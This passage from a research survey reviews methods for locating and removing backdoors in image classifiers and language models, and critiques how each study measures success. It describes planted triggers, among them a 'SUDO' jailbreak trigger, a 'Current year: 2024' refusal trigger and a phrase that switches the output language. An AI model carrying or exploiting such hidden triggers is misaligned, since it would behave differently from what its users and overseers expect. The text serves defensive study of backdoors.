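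Abad and colleagues tested the direction in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They ran 100 clean CIFAR-10 images through the network and moved its activations along $d$ without changing the images. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% when the activations moved 0.6 times as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

Moving along $d$ is therefore enough to produce the target class. But moving towards the average activations of any ordinary class should also raise that class's probability, so this result does not show that $d$ is unique to the backdoor. A useful control would repeat the test in a clean network, moving towards the average activations of an ordinary class.

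A defender without the trigger cannot calculate $d$, but can estimate it with Iwahana and colleagues' shortest shift. Their results fit the idea that the direction matters more than the top-ranked neurons, since retraining against the shift worked far better on CIFAR-10 than pruning those neurons.

### Other ways to reach the target class

Abad and colleagues argue that removing the original trigger's effect can leave the backdoor open to other triggers. If $g$ is the final layer, they define the backdoor region $R_t$ as a set of activations that the network assigns to the target class $t$:

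$$R_t \subseteq \{z : g(z)=t\}.$$

An alternative trigger is any other transformation $\pi'$ of the image that leads into this region, which they express as the requirement that

$$\Pr_x\big[g(\varphi(\pi'(x)))=t\big]$$

is large. But this formula checks only the prediction, not whether the activations resemble those that the original trigger produces. Later in the paper, $R_t$ becomes the entire set that the network assigns to $t$, which includes correctly classified images of the target class. By this definition, pasting a picture of a cat over every image would be an alternative trigger for "cat", even in a network without a backdoor.

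The search method is more specific. The feature-guided attack (FGA) changes the pixels of each image to maximise

$$J(x) = -L(f(x),t)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle,$$

where the second term rewards activations that lie further along the backdoor direction. The main experiments set $\beta$ to 1 and allowed each colour value to change by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each image gets its own pattern, so these triggers are not a single patch that an attacker could reuse.

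The guidance did not make the attack more successful. An ordinary targeted attack uses only the first term. With the same limit on pixel changes, it did at least as well as FGA on ResNet-18 networks in all 12 combinations of four backdoor types and three datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, it succeeded on 93.20% of images against the BadNets network, compared with 89.48% for FGA. FGA moved the activations further along $d$, but the attack could evidently succeed without this.

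The next experiment applied two defences, BAN and NAD, to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then ran FGA again. BAN retrains the network with noise in its neurons, while NAD retrains it to match the internal activity of a clean network. The table gives attack success after each defence.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | FGA after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | FGA after NAD |
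|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The introduction gives success rates above 90% after defences, but the rates in the table range from 63% to 87%. These are still far above the rates for the original triggers.

FGA's success does not establish that the backdoor survived. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can mislead ordinary classifiers too, so a targeted attack might work about as well on a network that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers worked no better than chance on clean networks, but they do not report a targeted attack on those networks.

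Changing the pixels to cause any error, rather than a particular one, rarely made the network predict the backdoor's target class. For the CIFAR-10 network with WaNet, only 1.03% of predictions under this attack were the target class. Small pixel changes therefore don't tend to produce the target class unless they are aimed at it, whereas small changes to the neurons often did in Wu and Wang's experiments.

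The team also tried retraining networks to classify FGA's altered images correctly. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, the patterns used in retraining still worked 96% to 99% of the time for BadNets, WaNet and the blended trigger. For the input-aware backdoor, their success fell to 18%, but new patterns with larger pixel changes reached 74%. Because retraining did not remove the patterns for the other three backdoors, those results give little evidence about whether other triggers would still work after a successful removal.

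According to the abstract, the paper proves that alternative triggers are inevitable, but its argument depends on unproved assumptions about the geometry of the activations. Even so, a list of neurons based on one trigger can be incomplete, as the paper warns, if another pattern reaches the target class through different neurons. The Trojan network that Neural Cleanse failed to repair by pruning is a clearer example.

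### Trigger-like neurons in clean networks

A network can also have a natural backdoor, which develops during training on clean data when a strong pattern in the images is associated with one class. The deer antlers that ABS found are an example. In a 2022 conference paper, *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Ding and colleagues recovered such triggers from four networks trained on clean data. For each network, they averaged attack success over triggers covering 2% to 12% of the image, and these averages ranged from 54% to 88%.

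They offer a common explanation for planted and natural backdoors. For a patch with pattern $p$ and mask $m$, the triggered images are the ones that satisfy

$$Ax=b, \qquad A=\operatorname{diag}(m), \quad b=Ap.$$

In images that contain the trigger, the pixels under the patch have fixed values and the rest can be anything. If the trigger always works, the network assigns this flat set of images to the target class. Wang and colleagues call the set a hyperplane, but a hyperplane fixes only one combination of pixel values, while a 3×3 colour patch fixes 27 separate values. Their theorem also assumes that no other trigger exists.

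They argue that a network can form this flat region when its neurons behave linearly. A ReLU is linear as long as its input stays positive. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 with a method that confines the backdoor to known neurons. On triggered images, the inputs to these neurons' ReLUs were positive. They found no such pattern on clean images, or in a clean network with or without the trigger.

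By this account, a backdoor neuron differs from a benign one in that the trigger keeps it on one linear piece of its activation function. But the comparison covers neurons that the training method forced to carry the backdoor, and it requires triggered images. A benign neuron with a large positive bias can also stay on the linear piece for every image. The account gives no way to distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural one.

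The neuron list may therefore be accurate about the network's behavior but misleading as evidence of an attack. This matters more for detection than for removal, because an attacker could exploit either kind of backdoor.

NONE is a defence based on this idea. It requires control of the training, so a buyer who receives only the finished network cannot use it. After a round of ordinary training, NONE looks for neurons that stay almost entirely on one linear piece. It divides each such neuron's activations into two groups and discards training images whose activations are far from the group it treats as normal. It then resets the suspect neurons to new starting weights and continues training.

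NONE reduced average attack success from 93.34% to 1.91% for planted backdoors, but only from about 71% to 41% for natural ones. In the tests of natural backdoors, it lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. It also failed on large triggers. In a CIFAR-10 network, attack success after the defence was 1.07% for a 3×3 patch, 32.27% for a 15×15 patch and 99.82% for a 20×20 patch, which covers 39% of the image.

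### Masks that allow shared neurons

Most pruning methods give each neuron one score and remove those on the wrong side of a threshold. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) introduces Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), which allows many channels to serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor. IMS learns two pruned versions of the same network, one meant to keep the ordinary task and lose the backdoor, and the other meant to do the reverse.

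Each channel has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $a$, determines which version keeps the channel, and the second, $s$, determines whether both can keep it. The two masks are

$$M=\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big),$$
$$I=\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and $k$ controls its steepness. With a steep step, the result is close to the following.

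| $a$ | $s$ | Network for the ordinary task ($M$) | Network for the backdoor ($I$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Keeps the channel | Removes it |
| 0 | 0 | Removes the channel | Keeps it |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | Keeps the channel | Keeps it |

The channels in the last row form a shared backbone. Without it, the method would have to split every layer into two separate networks that both worked.

IMS compares the probabilities that different versions of the network give to the classes. If $q$ and $r$ are two sets of probabilities, the agreement and disagreement losses are

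$$\mathcal{A}(q,r)=-\log\langle q,r\rangle, \qquad \mathcal{D}(q,r)=-\log(1-\langle q,r\rangle).$$

The first is small when both outputs strongly favour the same class, and the second is small when they favour different classes. Training then has three stages:

1. On clean images, IMS adjusts the masks so that $f_M$, the network with mask $M$, agrees with the original network $f$, while $f_I$ disagrees with it. This identifies channels that only the ordinary task needs.
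2. For each clean image $x$, it looks for an altered image $\hat x$ that changes the original network's prediction in a way that $f_I$ reproduces. It minimises $\mathcal{D}(f(\hat x),f(x))+\mathcal{A}(f(\hat x),f_I(\hat x))$. Because $f_I$ lacks the channels for the ordinary task, the change should tend to use the backdoor.
3. It adjusts the masks so that $f_M$ gives the original, correct prediction on both $x$ and $\hat x$.

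The full objective of the third stage is

$$\mathcal{A}(f_M(x),f(x))+\mathcal{A}(f_M(\hat x),f(x))+\mathcal{D}(f_I(x),f(x))+\mathcal{D}(f_I(\hat x),f(x))+\mathcal{A}(f(\hat x),f_I(\hat x))+\lambda\bar s,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of $s$ over all channels. The last term is supposed to prevent excessive pruning. As written, however, it pushes $s$ towards 0, which shrinks the shared backbone and allows more pruning.

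The defender does not need to know the trigger or the target class. In most of the tests, the network assigned more of the altered images to the real target class than an even split among the classes would give. IMS also removed the backdoor better when this share was higher. These results are more direct evidence that the search finds the backdoor than FGA, which measures success against a class chosen in advance.

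IMS does not separate two uses of the same channel. A channel in the shared backbone stays in the final network with both uses intact, so IMS works only if removing other channels is enough to disable the backdoor. IMS can also prune a shared channel that isn't needed for the ordinary task, such as neuron 4 in the invented network.

### Results with little clean data

Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS on 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The table gives median percentages, and lower is better for all three measures. Accuracy loss is relative to the original accuracy, and recovery shortfall measures how far the repaired network is from classifying triggered images correctly. All the methods prune the network except FT-SAM, which retrains it.

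| Clean images per class | Measure | Fine-Pruning | ANP | RNP | IMS | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attack success | 29.5 | 51.4 | 71.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | Accuracy loss | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 19.0 |
| 2 | Recovery shortfall | 66.5 | 65.8 | 90.2 | 38.9 | 55.3 |
| 10 | Attack success | 6.0 | 25.2 | 80.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 10 | Accuracy loss | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | Recovery shortfall | 56.1 | 58.5 | 93.3 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
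| 100 | Attack success | 12.4 | 16.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | Accuracy loss | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 | Recovery shortfall | 36.7 | 56.9 | 89.6 | 21.2 | 15.5 |

IMS had lower median attack success than the other pruning methods in every setting, but it also reduced accuracy more. With two images per class, the model lost more than a sixth of its original accuracy. The main advantage of IMS over FT-SAM was better recovery when clean data were scarce. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better on all three measures.

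The medians also don't show where IMS failed. It was less reliable against blended triggers and SSBA, an attack whose faint trigger differs from image to image, and its worst results were worse than FT-SAM's.

In a smaller test, the researchers applied IMS to vision transformers trained on German traffic signs. They pruned embedding dimensions, the numbers in the vectors that pass from one block to the next. Median attack success was at most 6.9% for BadNets and 0.1% for BppAttack, but between 67% and 73% for the input-aware attack, even with 100 clean images per class. In the convolutional networks that Yang and colleagues measured, the input-aware trigger overlapped strongly with the target class's features, but BppAttack overlapped even more, so overlap alone may not explain the difference.

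## Locating backdoor components in transformers and language models

In the vision transformers, IMS pruned entries of the vectors that pass from one block to the next. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are patches of an image or short pieces of text, and keeps one such vector for each token. Every layer reads the vector and adds to it, so after layer $l$ a token's vector is

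$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \sum_j a_{lj} + m_l .$$

Here $a_{lj}$ is the output of attention head $j$, a component that copies information from other tokens to this one. The feed-forward network, which contains ordinary neurons and processes each token separately, adds $m_l$.

A defender can look for a backdoor in the attention heads, the feed-forward neurons or the residual stream. Single entries of the residual stream are poor units to search because the heads and feed-forward networks read from and write to the stream through weight matrices, which can spread one feature over all the entries.

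Language models also change what counts as an output. They predict one token at a time, so the probability of a response $y$ with $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

The backdoored response takes the place of the target class. It may be a fixed sentence, a harmful answer the model would normally refuse to give, or a switch to another language. Sikka and colleagues could rank neurons for every class in turn, but a defender can't try every possible response, so they have to know or guess what the backdoor makes the model do.

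### One direction in a vision transformer

Vision transformers are an easier case than language models because they still have a fixed list of classes. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied publicly available backdoored networks with 12 blocks. At each layer, they subtracted the activations on a clean image from those on the triggered version and averaged the result over many images, which gives the vector of signed TAC values. The method needs the trigger to create the triggered images.

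To test whether the backdoor depends on this direction, they removed it from the weights. If $r$ is the direction scaled to length one, each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^\top W .$$

The new weights can no longer produce output along $r$. The table gives averages over the networks whose original attack success was at least 90%.

| Dataset | Networks | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before / after | Triggered images classified correctly after |
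|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% / 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% / 78.0% | 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% / 70.4% | 56.4% |

Only the blended attack on CIFAR-100 still worked. The success rate of every other attack fell below 5%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so classifying clean images evidently requires little of what these networks write along $r$.

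Karayalçin and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding the direction to the activations on clean images without changing the weights. When they steered every token at one layer, the predictions for 93.7% of clean images changed to the target class. Many vision transformers have an extra token that collects information from the whole image and determines the prediction. Steering only this token changed the predictions for 67.6% of clean images.

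The trigger's signal reaches the extra token at different depths in different attacks. A patch trigger affects a few tokens, and the network detects it there first, so steering the extra token has no effect in the early layers. Triggers that alter the whole image slightly, such as those of WaNet and BppAttack, reach the extra token earlier. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect such a trigger separately in every image patch. The pattern for each attack was similar across datasets and poisoning rates.

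They then used the direction to examine small pixel changes that cause errors. With WaNet and BppAttack, the changes that happened to produce the target class moved the activations along $r$ in the middle layers. With BadNets they did not, probably because the changes were too faint to imitate a visible patch. Some of the alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues describe may therefore use the backdoor while others do not.

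The study also tests a way to detect backdoors without the trigger or any images. A backdoor may create a shortcut from the first layers to the target class, so the researchers compared each class's output weights with the weights that the early layers use to write to the residual stream. A class scores highly if many products of these weights exceed a threshold, and the check reports a backdoor if the highest score is far above the second highest. It takes about a minute per network. The check worked well for WaNet and BppAttack, gave borderline results for SSBA and failed completely for patches. Even when it works, it identifies only the target class, not the components that carry the backdoor.

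### Scoring attention heads by substitution

In a language model, the trigger and the start of the response are at different tokens. Only attention moves information between tokens, so some heads must carry the trigger's signal. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for these heads in two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model with three backdoors:

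- **Label change.** A trigger sentence makes the model classify world news as sport.
- **Fixed output.** If a prompt begins with "Current year: 2024", the model refuses to help.
- **Jailbreak.** The word "SUDO" makes the model answer harmful requests.

They first trained small classifiers on the residual stream to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% from the first layer onwards. This is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the triggered prompts contain words that the clean ones lack, and a model without a backdoor would represent those words too.

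The next step tests the heads by intervening on them. Yu and colleagues recorded the average output $\bar a_{lj}$ of each head at the last token of the triggered prompts. They then ran clean prompts through the model, replaced one head's output with this average, and measured how much more likely the backdoored response $y'$ became:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_{lj} = P\big(y'\mid x,\ a_{lj}\to\bar a_{lj}\big)^{1/n} - P\big(y'\mid x\big)^{1/n}.$$

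The exponent $1/n$ turns the probability of an $n$-token response into an average per token. As in counterfactual attribution, the score concerns a response that the model does not give on clean prompts. As in excitation, the experimenter sets the activation by hand. A defender would need both the trigger and the backdoored response to calculate the score.

To check the scores, the team zeroed the outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads (about 3% of all heads). They also summed these heads' average outputs to form a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the residual stream on triggered prompts and added on clean ones, one layer at a time. The table gives attack success, with the best layer for each use of the vector.

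| Model and backdoor | Unchanged | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | Clean prompts, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label change | 100% | 9.68% | 1.61% | 48.39% |
| Llama, fixed output | 100% | 69.53% | 4.69% | 66.02% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.78% | 3.52% | 0.39% | 85.16% |
| Qwen, label change | 91.94% | 30.65% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen, fixed output | 100% | 90.62% | 25.00% | 48.05% |
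| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.91% | 54.30% | 55.86% | 26.56% |

The abstract reports that removing about 3% of the heads reduces attack success by over 90%, but this holds in only two of the six cases, both on Llama. The abstract of the ICML conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the claim.

The per-token average may be one reason a high score does not guarantee an effect. Once a model has written "I am sorry", the rest of a standard refusal is easy to predict. Suppose the last nine tokens of a ten-token response are almost certain after the first. If a head raises the probability of the first token from 0.001 to 0.1, the per-token average rises from 0.50 to 0.79, but the model will still usually start with a different token. In the Llama model with the fixed-output backdoor, one head raised the average by about 20 points, but removing the eight highest-scoring heads still left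 attack success at 99.22%.

The vector worked better than removing the heads in five of the six cases. Vectors made from randomly chosen heads had little effect, so the choice of heads matters. However, the vector contains the heads' average output on triggered prompts, not the difference between triggered and clean prompts, so subtracting it can also remove something the heads contribute to every prompt. The best layer also varied, and a defender without the trigger would have no direct way to choose it.

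### What a low attack success rate can hide

For the fixed-output backdoor, attack success is the share of responses that contain the exact sentence "I am sorry. I can not help with that". An independent researcher repeated these experiments on both models, got broadly similar rates, and then checked what the repaired models wrote instead.

With 32 heads removed, the Llama model produced the exact refusal sentence on 65% of triggered prompts that it had not seen in training, but it still refused about 99% of them. In 58 of 256 responses, it only changed the wording to some version of "We are sorry". Counting exact matches therefore made refusals appear to fall by more than 30 points, when they fell by about one point.

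The researcher used another language model to sort the responses into good answers, strange answers, wrong answers and refusals. A manual check of 280 responses suggested that it was right about 95% of the time, roughly as often as the researcher. From these labels the researcher calculated a behavioural attack success rate,

$$1-\frac{\text{good answers on triggered prompts}}{\text{good answers expected without the backdoor}},$$

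which is zero only if the model answers as well as it should. The table compares the two measures after subtracting the backdoor vector, each at its own best layer.

| Model | Reduction in exact-sentence rate (points) | Reduction in behavioural rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 95 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 28 |

The apparent location of the backdoor also depended on the measure. On Llama, the exact-sentence rate was lowest when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20, where 69.5% of the responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20.

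Removing heads also made both models start refusing harmless requests and give fewer good answers on clean prompts. This damage appeared no later than any benefit on triggered prompts. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a surviving backdoor with different wording, a damaged model, or both.

The replication covers one backdoor on two fairly small models, and a refusal is unusually easy to rephrase. The measure can also mislead for a jailbreak backdoor, since a model that answers harmful requests with nonsense would count as repaired. Image classifiers have a similar problem, so Dunnett and colleagues measured whether triggered images returned to their correct class.

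### Choosing components together

Scoring heads one at a time can miss components that matter only in combination. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead learns on-off masks for all units at once. A unit can be an attention head, a neuron, a whole layer or a single weight. The masks are exactly 0 or 1 when the model produces an output, but training updates them as continuous numbers because a hard step has no useful gradient.

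For backdoors, SafeSeek learns two masks, much as IMS does for image classifiers. One is trained to select units that produce the same responses to clean prompts as before and are unaffected by the trigger, and the other to select units that produce the backdoored response when the trigger is present. Training therefore requires triggered prompts and the backdoored responses.

Yu and colleagues highlight a backdoor circuit that contained 0.42% of the model. Removing it reduced attack success from 100% to 0.4%, while the model kept over 99% of its general performance. This suggests that the results for single heads were weak because of how the earlier method chose its components, though the models and units also differed.

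The team also concludes that the backdoor circuit is separate from the parts the model needs for ordinary work. Some of this separation comes from the training loss, which penalises overlap between the two masks. The preserved performance is better evidence, since it shows the model does not need the removed units for that work.

### Feed-forward neurons and trigger-like tokens

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can search for a substitute, as Neural Cleanse does for images. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCNIP, which does this for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. DeCNIP requires harmful and benign prompts and full access to the model. The defender does not need an exact response but has to know that the backdoor bypasses refusals.

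The search begins with three exclamation marks in front of a harmful prompt. It uses gradients to find replacement tokens that make the model's output resemble its output on benign prompts, tests random combinations of them, and keeps the best. The method is based on the team's observation that a trigger shifts the model's activations on harmful prompts towards its activations on benign prompts.

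DeCNIP then compares each feed-forward neuron's average activation with the substitute, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its average on ordinary harmful and benign prompts, $A_{\text{normal}}$. If both are positive, it selects the neuron when

$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda .$$

With $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$, the values used for Llama-2-7B, a neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, but one whose activation rises from 8 to 9.5 does not. In the parts of the network without a non-linear function, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by more than $\eta$. It shrinks the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, to a small fraction of their size instead of pruning the neurons.

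The table gives attack success with the original triggers, averaged over four attacks. It includes a defence that fine-tunes the whole model to refuse harmful requests without locating any neurons.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36% | 54.06% | 10.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08% | 52.67% | 0.18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01% | 2.05% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92% | 1.22% | 1.46% |
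| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 3.06% | 0.24% |

DeCNIP's advantage is large on the two Llama models. Li and colleagues report that the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks, so the low rates are not the result of severe damage to their general abilities.

It is less clear whether the selected neurons belong to the backdoor. The recovered strings worked about as often as the real triggers, but they were mostly garbled text unrelated to them. The search adapts GCG, a technique for finding strings that make ordinary models comply with harmful requests, so a string can succeed without using the backdoor. In that case, shrinking the neurons involved might strengthen refusals in general, which would also stop the real trigger. Running DeCNIP on models without a backdoor and comparing the selected neurons would help distinguish these explanations.

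The experiments also gave DeCNIP information that a defender would lack. Li and colleagues kept only strings that succeeded at least 90% as often as the original trigger, which can't be checked without that trigger. It is also unclear how much shrinking they used, because their table of settings lists a factor of 0.01, but the text gives 0.1 as the default and warns that very small factors damage the model.

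### Working back from the response to the trigger

A defender may be able to guess a harmful response without knowing what sets it off. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues try to recover the trigger from the response alone. They consider only triggers that have a meaning, such as a topic, not arbitrary strings.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of directions in a large dictionary:

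$$x \approx b+\sum_j h_j\,d_j .$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and most of the activations $h_j$ are zero on any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. If a feature activates on text about fruit, for example, they can infer that its direction in the residual stream represents fruit.

Qin and colleagues run benign prompts through the model and calculate the loss for the backdoored response, which measures how unlikely the model finds it. They average the gradient of this loss over the tokens and prompts to get a vector $\bar v$, and score each feature by

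$$s_j=d_j^\top \bar v .$$

A negative score means adding a little of the feature would make the response more likely. This method also attributes an output the model did not give. Unlike the ranking of Sikka and colleagues, it does not multiply the gradient by the feature's activation, so a feature that is inactive on every benign prompt can still score highly.

They tested the method on versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91% of prompts about fruit and 1% of other prompts. The two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests. A model without a backdoor might give a similar result, because the response mentions fruit. The method also worked with only the words "I won't answer", which is better evidence that it found the trigger.

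Another model responded only to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports. With unrelated prompts, the top ten features were about snow or had no connection to the trigger. Fruit features appeared when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. A gradient can miss one condition while the other is absent, much as ABS can miss a neuron that works only in combination with another.

For a third model, one researcher planted the backdoor and another looked for the trigger, knowing only the response. The second researcher used a stronger method, which learns a small combination of features that makes the model give the response when added to the residual stream. The candidate features included divine guidance and astrological signs. The researcher wrote prompts that combined them and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language. The simpler gradient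 method later ranked similar features in its top five.

Both methods failed in more realistic tests. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover peanuts from a warning about bananas. The top features concerned food safety, gluten and several unrelated subjects, but not peanuts. In another, they tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons. A feature for Martian minerals reached the top ten at only one of three layers, among features for punishment, biblical characters and waste. The stronger method found combinations of features that made the models give the right responses, but those features did not reveal the triggers.

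### Features that detect the trigger without controlling it

A feature can indicate that the trigger is present without helping to produce the response. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) tests these two roles separately in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a model continue an English prompt in French, and another three-word phrase makes it continue in German.

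They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward networks, and on the residual stream. To find features that respond to the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random training text. The translation requests help exclude features that merely indicate French. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and never on the others.

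They then removed up to ten of the best features on triggered prompts to test whether the backdoor depends on them, and added one of them to clean prompts to test whether it can cause the switch. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The three numbers in each row can come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger | Location of features | Best F1 | Fall in language switching after removal (points) | Clean prompts switched by adding a feature |
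|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| German | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 4 | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 92 | 0% |

All three locations had features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream controlled the response. The comparison favours the residual stream because it contains the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas removing a feature from the attention output at layer 15 leaves everything from layers 0 to 14 in place. Earlier work on the French trigger found that heads in the early layers combine its words into a signal, which the residual stream then carries to the last feed-forward network.

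The German results show that removing a behaviour can be easier than causing it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for one feature to induce it. But a feature from another of their autoencoders made the model switch to German on 93% of clean prompts, so the features chosen for detecting the trigger may not be the ones that produce German.

Layer 31, the last in the model, gives the clearest example of features with high attributions but little control over the output language. The researchers calculated gradient times activation for each feature, replacing the usual single logit with $M$, the total of the logits of selected French tokens minus the total for selected English tokens. The three features that had passed the minimum F1 for testing were among the 20 with the largest attributions on 92%, 92% and 68% of the triggered prompts. Yet adding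 any of them to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time. Removing all three from triggered prompts changed the rate of French from 71% to 77%, although their attributions would suggest a decrease.

Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as signs that the model has already chosen French. The definition of $M$ may also contribute to the mismatch, because a feature can raise the sum of many French logits without raising any single one above the highest English logit. Similarly, a neuron can raise a target logit without changing the predicted class.

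High attribution was also common among the tested features. Across all layers of the larger model, 63 of the 80 candidates for French had attributions among the 20 largest on at least half of the prompts. High attribution therefore does little to identify which candidates control the backdoor.

The team also trained autoencoders on trigger-free text, to approximate an audit by someone who does not know the triggers. At layer 15, features from these autoencoders switched 91% of clean prompts to French. But passing the activations through the autoencoders alone stopped most of the triggered switching, so the researchers could not test whether removing the features would disable the backdoor. At layer 26, removing features reduced switching from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

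These tests were only partly blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose the features. A feature that switches clean prompts to French could also exist in any bilingual model. Antoun and colleagues conclude that an auditor still needs triggered text to trace how the trigger leads to the response.
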